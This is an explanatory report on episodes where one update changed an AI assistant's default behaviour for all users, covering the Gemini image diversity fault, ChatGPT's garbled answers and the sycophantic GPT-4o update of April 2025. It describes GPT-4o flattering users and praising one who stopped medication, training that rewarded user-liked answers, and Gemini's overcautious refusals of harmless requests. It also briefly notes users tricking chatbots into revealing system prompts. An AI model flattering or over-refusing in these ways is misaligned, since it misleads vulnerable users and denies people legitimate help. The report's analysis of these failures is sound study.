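# Episodes where one update changed an AI assistant's behaviour for all its users

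## How one change reaches every conversation

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of the model behind ChatGPT to its users, and it finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger in ways the company had not intended. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

ChatGPT and its main rivals, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude, are AI assistants, which answer people in ordinary language. Each consists of a trained model and the instructions and software around it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion*. By December 2026 OpenAI put the number above 1.2 billion, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT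 AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Gemini's app had passed a billion monthly users that August, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026).

Those people all write to copies of the same few models, which run on servers the maker controls and follow the same standing instructions. When the maker changes one of these shared parts, the answers change for everyone who depends on it. Users don't have to install anything, and they usually don't have to agree to anything. Here, an update means any change the maker makes to a running assistant, even if the model itself stays the same. The default is how the assistant behaves when the user hasn't changed any settings.

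### The parts of a running assistant

When someone types a question, the maker's software puts a system prompt in front of it. This prompt contains standing instructions about manner, length and forbidden topics, and users usually can't see it. The software may also add notes saved from earlier chats or pages from a web search. In some products, a router then chooses which of several models will answer. That model computes a probability for every possible next word, draws one, and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Safety filters may screen the question or the answer, and serving software spreads the computation over many chips.

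Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort changes to an AI assistant into three layers. Model-layer changes alter the weights. System-layer changes alter what surrounds the weights, including the system prompt, filters, routing, search and other tools, and how much computing each answer may use. Surface-layer changes cover differences between the places where people use the same model, such as the chat app and the interface for programmers, and switches from one model to another during a conversation.

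Of these ways to change an assistant, changing the weights has the deepest effect and is the hardest to control. A maker first trains a model on a large amount of text, then puts it through post-training, which shapes its manner, its values and what it refuses. OpenAI describes two steps in post-training. In one, the model learns from a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. In the other, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, reward signals score them, and the training process adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A reward signal may represent correctness, safety, or simply whether users like the answer. The mix of signals determines how the model behaves, and the weights contain no line such as "be polite" that an engineer could correct afterwards. Abraham and Bucknall also include compression in the model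 layer. A maker can save money by storing the weights at lower numerical precision, which can affect the answers.

The system prompt, by contrast, is ordinary text that anyone can read and edit. In January 2026 OpenAI made its model GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default, through a change its *Model Release Notes* list as a "personality system prompt update". Small edits can do more harm than expected. In April 2026 Anthropic told Claude Code, its assistant for programmers, to keep final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more. One of the company's wider tests later showed a 3% drop for two models, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

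Routing matters because one product name can cover several models. Fortune (2025) listed the variants behind GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025: a main model, a small fast one, and slower "thinking" versions that reason at length before they answer. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the switch between them had failed for part of the day and that, as a result, "GPT-5 seemed way dumber" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). The models' weights had not changed. In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on its cheapest subscription, and gave them the fast model by default. Few people seem to pick the slower model on their own. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reported that the router had raised the share of free users who reached a reasoning model from under 1% to 7%.

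Content filters can make the same model behave differently on different services. Microsoft's Azure service turns on filtering that OpenAI's own programming interface lacks, so GPT-5 can answer a request through OpenAI's interface that Azure blocks.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how long a model works on a problem before it replies. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default in Claude Code from high to medium, because long waits were making the program look frozen. Users complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a selector to show users that they could change the level, but it reports that most stayed on medium.

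Serving software should not affect what an assistant writes, and when it works correctly it has very little effect. In August 2025, a faulty configuration on some of Anthropic's servers occasionally gave a high probability to words that did not belong in the answer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives the example of a Thai greeting in the middle of an English reply.

### Testing, release and withdrawal

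Makers normally try an update on a small group of users before releasing it to everyone. After its own evaluations, OpenAI runs an A/B test in which a small number of users get the new version. The company compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired answers and their patterns of use with those of everyone else. Anthropic deploys first to small "canary" groups. A staged rollout then extends the update to growing shares of users over hours or days. If something goes wrong, the maker can attempt a rollback, which returns users to an earlier version.

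A maker may or may not announce these changes. Abraham and Bucknall, who also scored nine companies on their disclosure, define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see without corresponding public disclosure. In practice, they look for a notice that ties the change to a named version and a date. The size of the change and the layer where it is made don't matter, so an undisclosed change to a safety filter counts even if the model's weights stay the same.

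A prompt edit reaches users much faster than new weights do. No company gives a figure for how fast a prompt edit takes effect, but minutes is a fair estimate, since the software attaches the prompt to each new request. A different kind of repair offers a rough comparison. In December 2025 a network routing error cut off requests to several Claude models, and engineers found and reversed it in under 80 minutes, by the times in Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025). New weights need fresh post-training and evaluation, and OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, about one every ten weeks. So when a model misbehaves, its maker tends to change the prompt first. In July 2025 xAI found that its model Grok 4 was consulting the views of the company's owner, Elon Musk, before answering. xAI rewrote the system prompt while a fix to the model itself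 was still "in the works", according to The Decoder (2025).

Restoring old weights is quicker than training new ones, because the old ones still exist, but it still takes time. In April 2025, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the worst of the flattery. It started the full rollback on Monday and needed about 24 hours to complete it without destabilising the service.

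Still, the speed at which a company can change an assistant for all its users explains only part of how long a bad update lasts. The table compares six changes. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* describes one of them, a code change that caused a fault in Grok by feeding it outdated instructions.

| Change | Part | Went live | Stopped or undone | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
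| Retrained GPT-4o | Weights | 24–25 April 2025 | 28 April, over about 24 hours | OpenAI |
| Outdated instructions in Grok | Code feeding the prompt | 7 July 2025 | After 16 hours | Engadget |
| Requests to the wrong Claude servers | Routing | 5 August 2025 | Fix from 4 September | Anthropic |
| Stray words in Claude's answers | Serving software | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | Anthropic |
| Lower reasoning effort in Claude Code | Setting | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Anthropic |
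| Length limit in Claude Code | System prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Anthropic |

Noticing the fault, finding its cause or deciding to act took up much of each interval. The length limit was a couple of lines of text, and Anthropic removed it as soon as a test exposed the harm, but by then it had passed several weeks of internal testing and been live for four days. A setting is about the easiest thing to change back, but the lower effort setting lasted almost five weeks because Anthropic first tried to persuade users to adjust it themselves.

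### What counts as an episode

Companies update their AI assistants constantly, and most updates interest no one else. In this report, an episode is a change that has one cause inside the company, alters the assistant's default behaviour, and reaches most of a product's users within hours or days.

The single-cause condition excludes changes that come from users, such as many people learning the same trick to get around a filter. It also separates faults that look like one fault from outside. Users remembered Anthropic's lowered effort setting and its length limit together with a third change, a bug that made Claude Code forget its earlier reasoning. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. The condition about defaults excludes optional features, such as a new voice that users must select.

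Reach is the hardest condition to check because outsiders can seldom measure it. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 probably fails this condition. It affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour, and about 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one message misrouted. A smaller episode from late 2026 is harder to classify. People complained that ChatGPT had stopped addressing them by name, and an OpenAI employee, Justin Bleuel, conceded that the company had "overcorrected" after asking an earlier model to use names less. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) collected the complaints. The cause was inside OpenAI and the default behaviour changed, but complaints on social media cannot show what share of users the change reached.

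### The limits of "all users at once"

Even the April 2025 update did not reach everyone at once; it took two days to go out. Other releases have been slower and less even. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ordinary chats on 7 October 2026, paying users got it first and free users had to wait until the next day, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — 更新紀錄*, the product's release notes. Most paying users got GPT-6 Sol, while free users got GPT-6 Luna. Earlier that year, GPT-5.3 Instant rolled out over several days and stayed off in business and university workspaces unless an administrator enabled it, TechInformed reported. When GPT-5.5 Instant succeeded it, paying users could keep the old model for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). People who pay, or whose employer pays, can often delay an update, while free users generally get the new default on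 the day it arrives.

A change can also be limited to one product. Software companies build the same models into their own products through a programming interface, or API. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but not from the API. An update to GPT-5.2 Instant that month reached both. Developers could call the updated model by the name "gpt-5.2-chat-latest", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*, and names of this kind point to the newest version. The outdated instructions of July 2025 affected Grok's account on the social network X, where it replies to posts in public. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven companies with both a chatbot and an API disclose which dated version of a model the chatbot is running, so a researcher who tests the API cannot be sure of studying the version the public uses.

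Users can adjust a default through settings. ChatGPT lets them choose a base style and change its warmth or use of emoji. How well this protects users depends on how many change the settings, and the Claude Code case gives little reason to expect that many will, even when the users are programmers and the notice is on their screens.

An update can affect some users more than others. Memory is one reason, since an assistant that keeps notes on its users gives each of them a slightly different conversation. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made the flattery of April 2025 worse, though it had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly. Server routing can also make the effects uneven. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a person whose request went to the wrong server in August 2025 was likely to be sent there again, while others noticed nothing.

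Answers also vary by chance, because the model draws each word at random from its probabilities. Two people who ask the same question at the same moment will usually get different wording and sometimes different advice. Programmers can reduce this variation with certain settings, but those settings do not guarantee that the same version of the model will still be running next week. An update therefore changes the probabilities for every user but the next answer for only some of them. Suppose an update raises the chance that an answer opens with praise from 10% to 40%. Six users in ten will see no praise at the start of their next answer and have no reason to suspect a change. Over 100 million answers, however, 30 million more will open with praise than before. A user who compared ten answers from the week before the update with ten from the week after would expect one to open with praise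 in the first set and four in the second, and might well put the difference down to luck. Anthropic had far more information than any single user, but still found the first complaints of August 2025 hard to tell from the usual feedback.

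## February 2024: Gemini's pictures of people and ChatGPT's garbled answers

In early February 2024, Google gave its chatbot Bard the ability to generate images. It renamed the chatbot Gemini on 8 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024). Three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, because users had shown that it could draw a pope as a woman and German soldiers of 1943 as Black or Asian. In the same week, a fault at OpenAI made ChatGPT give some users nonsensical answers for several hours.

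### From launch to pause

9to5Google traced the outcry to a post on X that showed Gemini's responses to ordinary requests for pictures of Australian, American, British and German women. All the women in the pictures had darker skin. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product at Google, said such pictures were not incorrect.

Users then asked for pictures of historical figures, which could be factually wrong. According to The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024), one viral post showed that Gemini had answered a request for a portrait of an American Founding Father with a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another darker-skinned man, all in colonial dress. The same post showed an Indian woman and a Black man as popes. Elon Musk and the psychologist Jordan Peterson spread these posts further, and the New York Post put one of the pictures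 on its front page on Thursday 22 February. A Black pope was plausible, since several cardinals whom observers considered contenders for the papacy were Black Africans, as The Washington Post noted. But the Catholic Church bars women from the office, and none of the Founding Fathers was Asian.

Google responded on the Wednesday that generating a wide range of people was generally a good thing, but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". On Thursday morning it paused pictures of people. Popular Science tried Gemini that morning and could not get an image of any kind (*Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race*).

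Nobody outside Google knows how often the fault occurred. Before the pause, a Washington Post reporter asked for a beautiful woman, a handsome man, an influencer, an engineer, a teacher and a gay couple, and got white people. A reporter for The Verge, in an article quoted at downes.ca, asked for an American woman and got two white-looking women among the results. The Associated Press, in a report carried by WSVN as *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*, could not verify which prompts produced the viral pictures. The fault seems to have changed how likely each result was, and people naturally posted the strangest ones.

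On Friday 23 February, Google published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), that identified two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because it reasoned that someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, probably does not want to see only one ethnicity. That tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and it refused some harmless requests that it treated as sensitive.

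This growing caution explains a complaint that the tuning alone does not. Gemini often failed to fulfil requests for pictures of white people (Michigan Public, 2024), including explicit ones. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) reproduced a post by a user who had made a game of trying to get a picture of a white man and had not yet succeeded. A rule that varies the people shown when a request doesn't specify them should not affect requests that do. Raghavan agreed that anyone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one, and wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any group. He did not explain how the caution had grown.

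Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, hoped to restore pictures of people within "the next couple of weeks, few weeks", according to PhoneArena's *Google’s Gemini AI image tool will be up in no time*. On 28 August 2024, six months after the pause, Google announced that they would return with a newer model, Imagen 3, first for paying subscribers who wrote in English. Google still ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, pictures of minors, and very violent or sexual scenes. It later scheduled the shutdown of all its Imagen models for 17 August 2026 and directed developers to image models in the Gemini family, according to Firebase's *ย้ายข้อมูลจาก Imagen ไปยังโมเดล Gemini Nano Banana*.

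### How the diversity instruction probably worked

Gemini passed each request for a picture to Imagen 2, a separate Google model that turns a written description into an image. Software could therefore alter the user's words before they reached Imagen 2. Raghavan wrote only that Google had "tuned" the feature, which could mean new training or new instructions. Several outsiders concluded that Google was rewriting the requests.

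About two weeks before the pause, Peter Gostev published a prompt on LinkedIn that made Gemini reveal the instructions it used for images, according to McKay's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*. Gostev observed that the altered requests explicitly mentioned different ethnicities. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) likewise described a system that seemed to insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary", and cited an X user who had persuaded Gemini to describe it. A chatbot can make up an answer about its own instructions, which is a known weakness of this kind of evidence.

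Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, gave a much more detailed account, which came from unnamed Google employees:

1. Gemini recognises that the user wants a picture and sends the request to a smaller language model.
2. The smaller model rewrites the request to add diversity. Google had trained it on examples from a third model, which worked from a diversity instruction several pages long.
3. The image model checks the rewritten request against safety rules, draws the pictures, checks them again and returns them.

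In Solana's example, a request for an auto mechanic becomes several: an Asian mechanic laughing, an African American woman with a wrench, and a Native American man in a hard hat. Solana was openly hostile to Google, and Google did not confirm the account. Gostev's account differs on one detail, since it suggests that the main chatbot's own instructions changed the request.

Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, told The Washington Post that Google might have produced the pictures by adding terms to requests or by sorting the results. With sorting, the system could draw ten pictures, rank those with darker skin higher and show the user the top four. Sorting would have left the user's words unchanged, so Gostev's observation counts against that explanation.

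Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* adds indirect evidence that Google rewrote users' requests to Gemini. Written for developers who use Imagen, it describes a language model that adds detail to each request before the image model receives it, unless the developer turns this off. The document concerns a different product, and its description of the tool does not mention diversity, but it shows that rewriting was a normal technique at Google. Rewriting is therefore the likely mechanism, though this remains an inference. Google confirmed that it had tried to show a range of people and that the attempt had failed. It declined to answer The Washington Post's questions, and Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* noted at the time that Google had not confirmed the instruction.

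If the inference is right, Imagen 2 drew roughly what the rewritten request described. The user saw the original request and the finished picture, but not the rewritten version.

### The stereotypes behind the tuning

Google was trying to correct a real bias in image models. These models learn from pictures and captions collected from the web, mostly from the United States and Europe, and tend to reproduce whatever the web most often associates with a word. Users of DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in April 2022, found that it usually drew chief executives as white men and angry men as Black, according to Ars Technica. When The Washington Post asked another model, Stable Diffusion XL, for pictures of a person receiving social services, it drew only non-white people, most of them with darker skin. In reality, 63% of Americans who received food stamps were white and 27% were Black, so the model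 exaggerated an existing inequality rather than merely copying it.

In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) asked DALL-E 3 for "a successful person" 20 times and got 20 pictures of someone who appeared to be a young white man in Western business dress. DALL-E 3 also used a language model to expand short requests, and Baum and Villasenor could read the expanded versions. None of the 20 mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, so the image model had supplied those itself.

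They also found that the assistant corrected for stereotypes erratically. When asked for "a group of rich people", the language model wrote "a diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed some range of skin tones. When asked for "rich people", it added nothing about diversity, and the pictures showed little variety. These tests show that one assistant could stereotype people and clumsily correct for it at the same time, but they covered only one product and a few phrases, in March and April 2024, so they cannot measure the bias of Imagen 2.

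OpenAI had introduced such a correction in July 2022 for requests that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". A rule that checks only for words about race would also apply to "a German soldier in 1943", although a person would understand the soldier's race from the date and country. OpenAI's early results were sometimes awkward too, as Ars Technica recalled, but the company was small and few people paid attention. Ars Technica had also noticed a similar correction in Meta's image generator in December 2023.

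### Political bias or a crude repair

Many critics saw the pictures as evidence of Google's politics. The investor Paul Graham called them "a self-portrait of Google's bureaucratic corporate culture", in a post that McKay quoted. Former employees told The Free Press that the company put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of excellence. In the same article, which Mind Matters (2024) quoted, one former researcher called the model "just a reflection of the people who trained it". Representative Jim Jordan demanded Google's documents on Gemini as part of an inquiry into whether the Biden administration had pressed technology companies to censor speech, according to a House Judiciary Committee press release (2024).

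Google's leaders conceded some of this. Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* published a memo in which Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told staff that some responses had "shown bias" and called that "completely unacceptable". Google co-founder Sergey Brin acknowledged that Gemini "leans left", according to Fox Business' *Google co-founder says company 'definitely messed up' on Gemini's image generation*. Some complaints were about text. The Press and Journal reported that Gemini had replied that there was "no right or wrong answer" to a question comparing Musk's influence on society with Hitler's. Tuning for pictures cannot explain that reply, so any argument that Gemini has a general political lean has to rest on its text answers rather than its pictures.

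The historical pictures are better explained as a crude attempt to correct stereotypes than as a deliberate falsification of history. OpenAI had used a similar technique before Google did, the stereotypes were well documented, and the results served no obvious political purpose. Someone who wanted to promote minorities would have little apparent reason to draw them as Nazis. Ars Technica relayed The Verge's point that some of the pictures erased the history of race and gender discrimination, which is unlikely to have been a progressive aim. Solana's sources claimed that colleagues had warned the Gemini team before launch. If so, Google released a fault it knew about, which is worse than an oversight but still isn't deliberate falsification. Even Solana, who wrote of a "DEI hivemind", thought Google's deeper problem was that nobody was in charge.

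The political interpretation is more convincing for ordinary requests. Google decided for every user that unspecified people in pictures should vary by ethnicity. Leaving the image model unadjusted would also have been a decision, and would have skewed the results in its own way. Adobe took another approach, adjusting the people in its pictures to the ethnicities common in the user's region unless the user explicitly asked for something else. The technical evidence does not settle which default is fair, because that is a question of values. The analyst Ben Thompson wrote in Stratechery that he could understand Google's concern for hypothetical scenes but not for actual history, and Raghavan made nearly the same distinction.

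The refusals are harder to excuse because users reported that they affected one group more than others, which excessive caution does not have to do. Google called the behaviour unintended, and that may well be true, but it published nothing that would let an outsider check.

### A fault that was there at launch

The instruction probably lacked an exception for history from the start, or close to it, since Gostev published it within about a week of the launch. Gemini therefore fits awkwardly in a series about updates. The launch was an update in the broad sense, because Google added pictures to Bard, an assistant already in use, but it did not replace an earlier way of drawing people. There were no earlier pictures to compare with the new ones, so the episode offers no evidence of a step change, an abrupt and lasting shift in an assistant's existing answers. The growing caution may be different,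 because Raghavan wrote that it developed "over time", which could mean after the launch or during development.

Google also had no earlier image feature to roll back to, so it could only switch the pictures off. The pause fits the idea of an update better than the launch does, because a single decision one morning removed an ability that everyone with the feature had been using. Gemini belongs in the series because one company's choice shaped the pictures of all its users, and because the argument over that choice continued for years after the feature ended.

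### "Woke AI" in federal purchasing

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Its first example is a "major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order doesn't name a company, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* attributed the cases to Gemini and Meta's image generator.

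According to the order, the model did this because its training put DEI requirements above accuracy. That goes further than the evidence. Google attributed the behaviour to a missing exception, not to a ranking that put diversity first. Solana's sources described a small model trained to add diversity, but nothing suggests that Google trained the image model itself that way.

The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. It does not regulate what companies offer the public. "Truth-seeking" requires truthful answers to factual questions, with priority for historical accuracy. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company may meet this principle by disclosing its system prompt or similar documents. Google might therefore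 have satisfied the neutrality principle by publishing its diversity instruction, but Gemini's pictures of soldiers from 1943 would still have failed the truth-seeking principle because they were historically inaccurate.

The White House budget office turned the order into instructions for agencies that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Agencies must collect basic documents about each model, and may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. For tools that generate images, like the one in the order's leading example, they need to apply the guidance only "where practicable". The instructions lapse after two years unless the budget office extends them.

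Agencies have since applied the order with varying strictness. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued in May, contains one of the stricter contract clauses. By default, a system's answers must not favour any party, ideology or viewpoint. The contractor must test for bias, where feasible with "prompt pairs", requests that differ only in a detail such as the political party they mention. The department can withhold payment if the contractor does not correct a failure in time.

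The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, settled on softer wording. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had objected to its draft (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). The final clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and asks contractors for "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factually (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October, and formal rulemaking is still to follow (Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). A day later, the Pentagon sent its buyers template contract language and reminded them that they must comply with the order (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI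 procurements*, 2026).

Two of these clauses cover updates in general, not just ideology. The Department of Energy requires advance written notice of material changes likely to affect a model's factuality, neutrality or safety. GSA requires notice within seven days of a material change that makes a model more biased, less safe or less truthful. The government secured these promises as a customer, but members of the public who use the same models have no such contract.

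### ChatGPT's hours of nonsense

On Tuesday 20 February 2024, the day before the argument over Gemini's pictures reached its height, ChatGPT began answering some people in a mixture of English, Spanish and gibberish. In some conversations it repeated one phrase until the screen was full, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT gone berserk giving nonsensical responses*. One user reported the same problem in the version OpenAI sells to companies.

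VentureBeat's *ChatGPT goes off the rails with gibberish answers* reported that OpenAI posted its first public notice at 3:40 p.m. Pacific time and announced seven minutes later that it had identified the issue. OpenAI was monitoring a repair by 5 p.m. and declared ChatGPT normal again at 11:14 p.m., just over seven and a half hours after the first notice. The fault itself lasted somewhat longer, since users had to run into it before OpenAI could investigate their reports.

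OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traced the nonsense to a fault in the software that runs the model, introduced by an "optimization to the user experience". A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. After the change, the small programs that do the model's arithmetic gave wrong results on certain arrangements of graphics chips, and the model chose slightly wrong numbers. Neighbouring numbers can stand for unrelated pieces of text, so even a slightly wrong number could produce a word that made no sense. The model then continued from text that included the wrong word, so one error could lead to more.

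No one at OpenAI had intended ChatGPT's garbled answers, and no one outside the company suspected that they had. The fault involved no value judgment for anyone to defend or attack, and OpenAI knew that a repaired ChatGPT would write coherent sentences again. Google, by contrast, had to decide when a picture should show a range of people before it could correct Gemini's pictures.

The garbled answers were also much easier to recognise. Anyone can see that a paragraph makes no sense, but a viewer can't tell from a single picture of a Black firefighter or an Asian teacher that software has altered the request. Gostev had published Gemini's instruction about two weeks before it became a scandal. Among serving faults, too, the conspicuous ones seem to get attention sooner. The occasional stray words in Claude's answers, for example, went on for eight days.

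## April 2025: the ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Flattery is harder to recognise than gibberish because any one compliment might be deserved. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that praised users so freely that some complained almost at once. The company had first tested it on a small group of users, who liked it.

### From release to rollback

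OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did little to announce it. Its release notes for 25 April mentioned better timing in saving memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Altman posted that the model's intelligence and personality had both improved. By 26 April he had also admitted that it "glazes too much" (slang for heaping praise on someone) and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

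According to OpenAI, the company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and spent the next two days watching early use and feedback. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It patched the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback that took a day. Free users got the earlier version back overnight, and Altman said paying users would have it later on Tuesday.

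Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, wrote of the Sunday patch that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had now found a fix. The programmer Willison (2025) published the prompt from before and after the patch, which another user had tricked ChatGPT into revealing. The new prompt included instructions to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The model had previously been instructed to "try to match the user's vibe", but OpenAI later confirmed that this phrase had not caused the problem, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer.

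The behaviour came from the model's weights, so new instructions could only soften it. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, said this at the time. OpenAI later agreed that a system prompt is easy to change but affects answers less than post-training does.

### What ChatGPT wrote

VentureBeat (2025) reproduced an alarming answer to a test message from an X account that often criticises AI. The user claimed to have stopped taking their medication and left their family, who were supposedly responsible for radio signals coming through the walls. ChatGPT praised the user for taking control of their life and added, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." The BBC's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* described a similar reply to a Reddit user who said they had decided to stop taking medication. OpenAI declined to comment on that case.

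Other answers were merely absurd. VentureBeat (2025) later reported that when a user proposed selling literal "shit on a stick" as a joke gift, ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. Josh Whiton, who calls himself an AI philosopher, asked about his IQ in deliberately misspelled and ungrammatical English, and ChatGPT put it "easily in the 130–145 range".

Even if a user staged the question, the reply shows what the model could write to someone who asked it sincerely. But screenshots can't show how often the model wrote such replies, and OpenAI didn't give a rate in either of its two public explanations. Screenshots also can't show how the previous version would have answered the same questions, which matters because that version had a reputation for flattery too.

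The complaints came mainly from X and Reddit. Emmett Shear, who had run OpenAI for 72 hours during its leadership crisis of 2023, was among the critics. One X user complained that the model was also ignoring custom instructions, the text in which people tell ChatGPT how to behave. If that was common, asking for less praise in those instructions would have done little to prevent the flattery. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, argued that people noticed only because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant".

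### How the training tipped towards flattery

OpenAI builds an update by testing many small changes to the training process separately, combining the promising ones in a single model, and evaluating that model for release. In April, the candidates included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

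Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. According to OpenAI, the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small calculation shows how changes that look harmless on their own can do this together. Suppose someone asks whether to open a café that serves soggy cereal, and the model drafts two replies. The primary signal gives the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. A signal based on thumbs ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings carry a weight *w* and the primary signal carries the rest, the total scores are:

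- candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*
- flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*

| Weight on thumbs ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering reply scores higher than the candid one once *w* passes one third. If two changes each shift the balance by 0.2, the candid reply still scores higher when an engineer tests either change alone, but the flattering reply scores higher when both are in place. Reinforcement learning then makes replies like it more likely. These numbers are invented. OpenAI has not published its weights, and it does not explain in its account how changes to memory or fresher data would have diluted the primary signal.

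The company called all this an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They reported that teams examining the update found a single cause, which was that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The two accounts are compatible, but how much each change contributed remains unknown.

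It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. Commenting on OpenAI's longer explanation, Willison (2025) was surprised that the company seemed to be training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data for the first time, after collecting it for years. Yet *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter statement OpenAI published days earlier, described such ratings as an ordinary part of teaching its models. The separate reward signal may have been new, rather than the use of ratings.

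There is even less evidence about the role of memory. The update changed when GPT-4o saved notes about its users, and OpenAI saw cases in which memory made the flattery worse. But those cases may explain only why certain conversations went badly, not why the whole model changed.

### Why the tests passed it

Before release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions that covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of these tests tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. They also covered questions about suicide and health, but they were not designed to catch a model that was too agreeable with ordinary people. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

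This gap is hard to excuse. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to be sycophantic, and a rough check would have taken OpenAI little effort. Hill and Valentino-DeVries noted that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, lists two public collections of test questions on the subject. Tim Duffy, an independent developer, built another within days of the outcry.

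The technologists also listed signs that the company had been cutting back on safety work, including a Financial Times report that it had sharply reduced the time and resources for testing. These signs may reflect the company's priorities, but they do not explain this failure well, because more hours spent on the existing tests would not have measured sycophancy.

The A/B test had a different weakness. It relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update's new reward signal came from the same kind of ratings. Training had therefore already pushed the model towards answers that would do well in the test, so a good result added little independent evidence that the answers were good for people.

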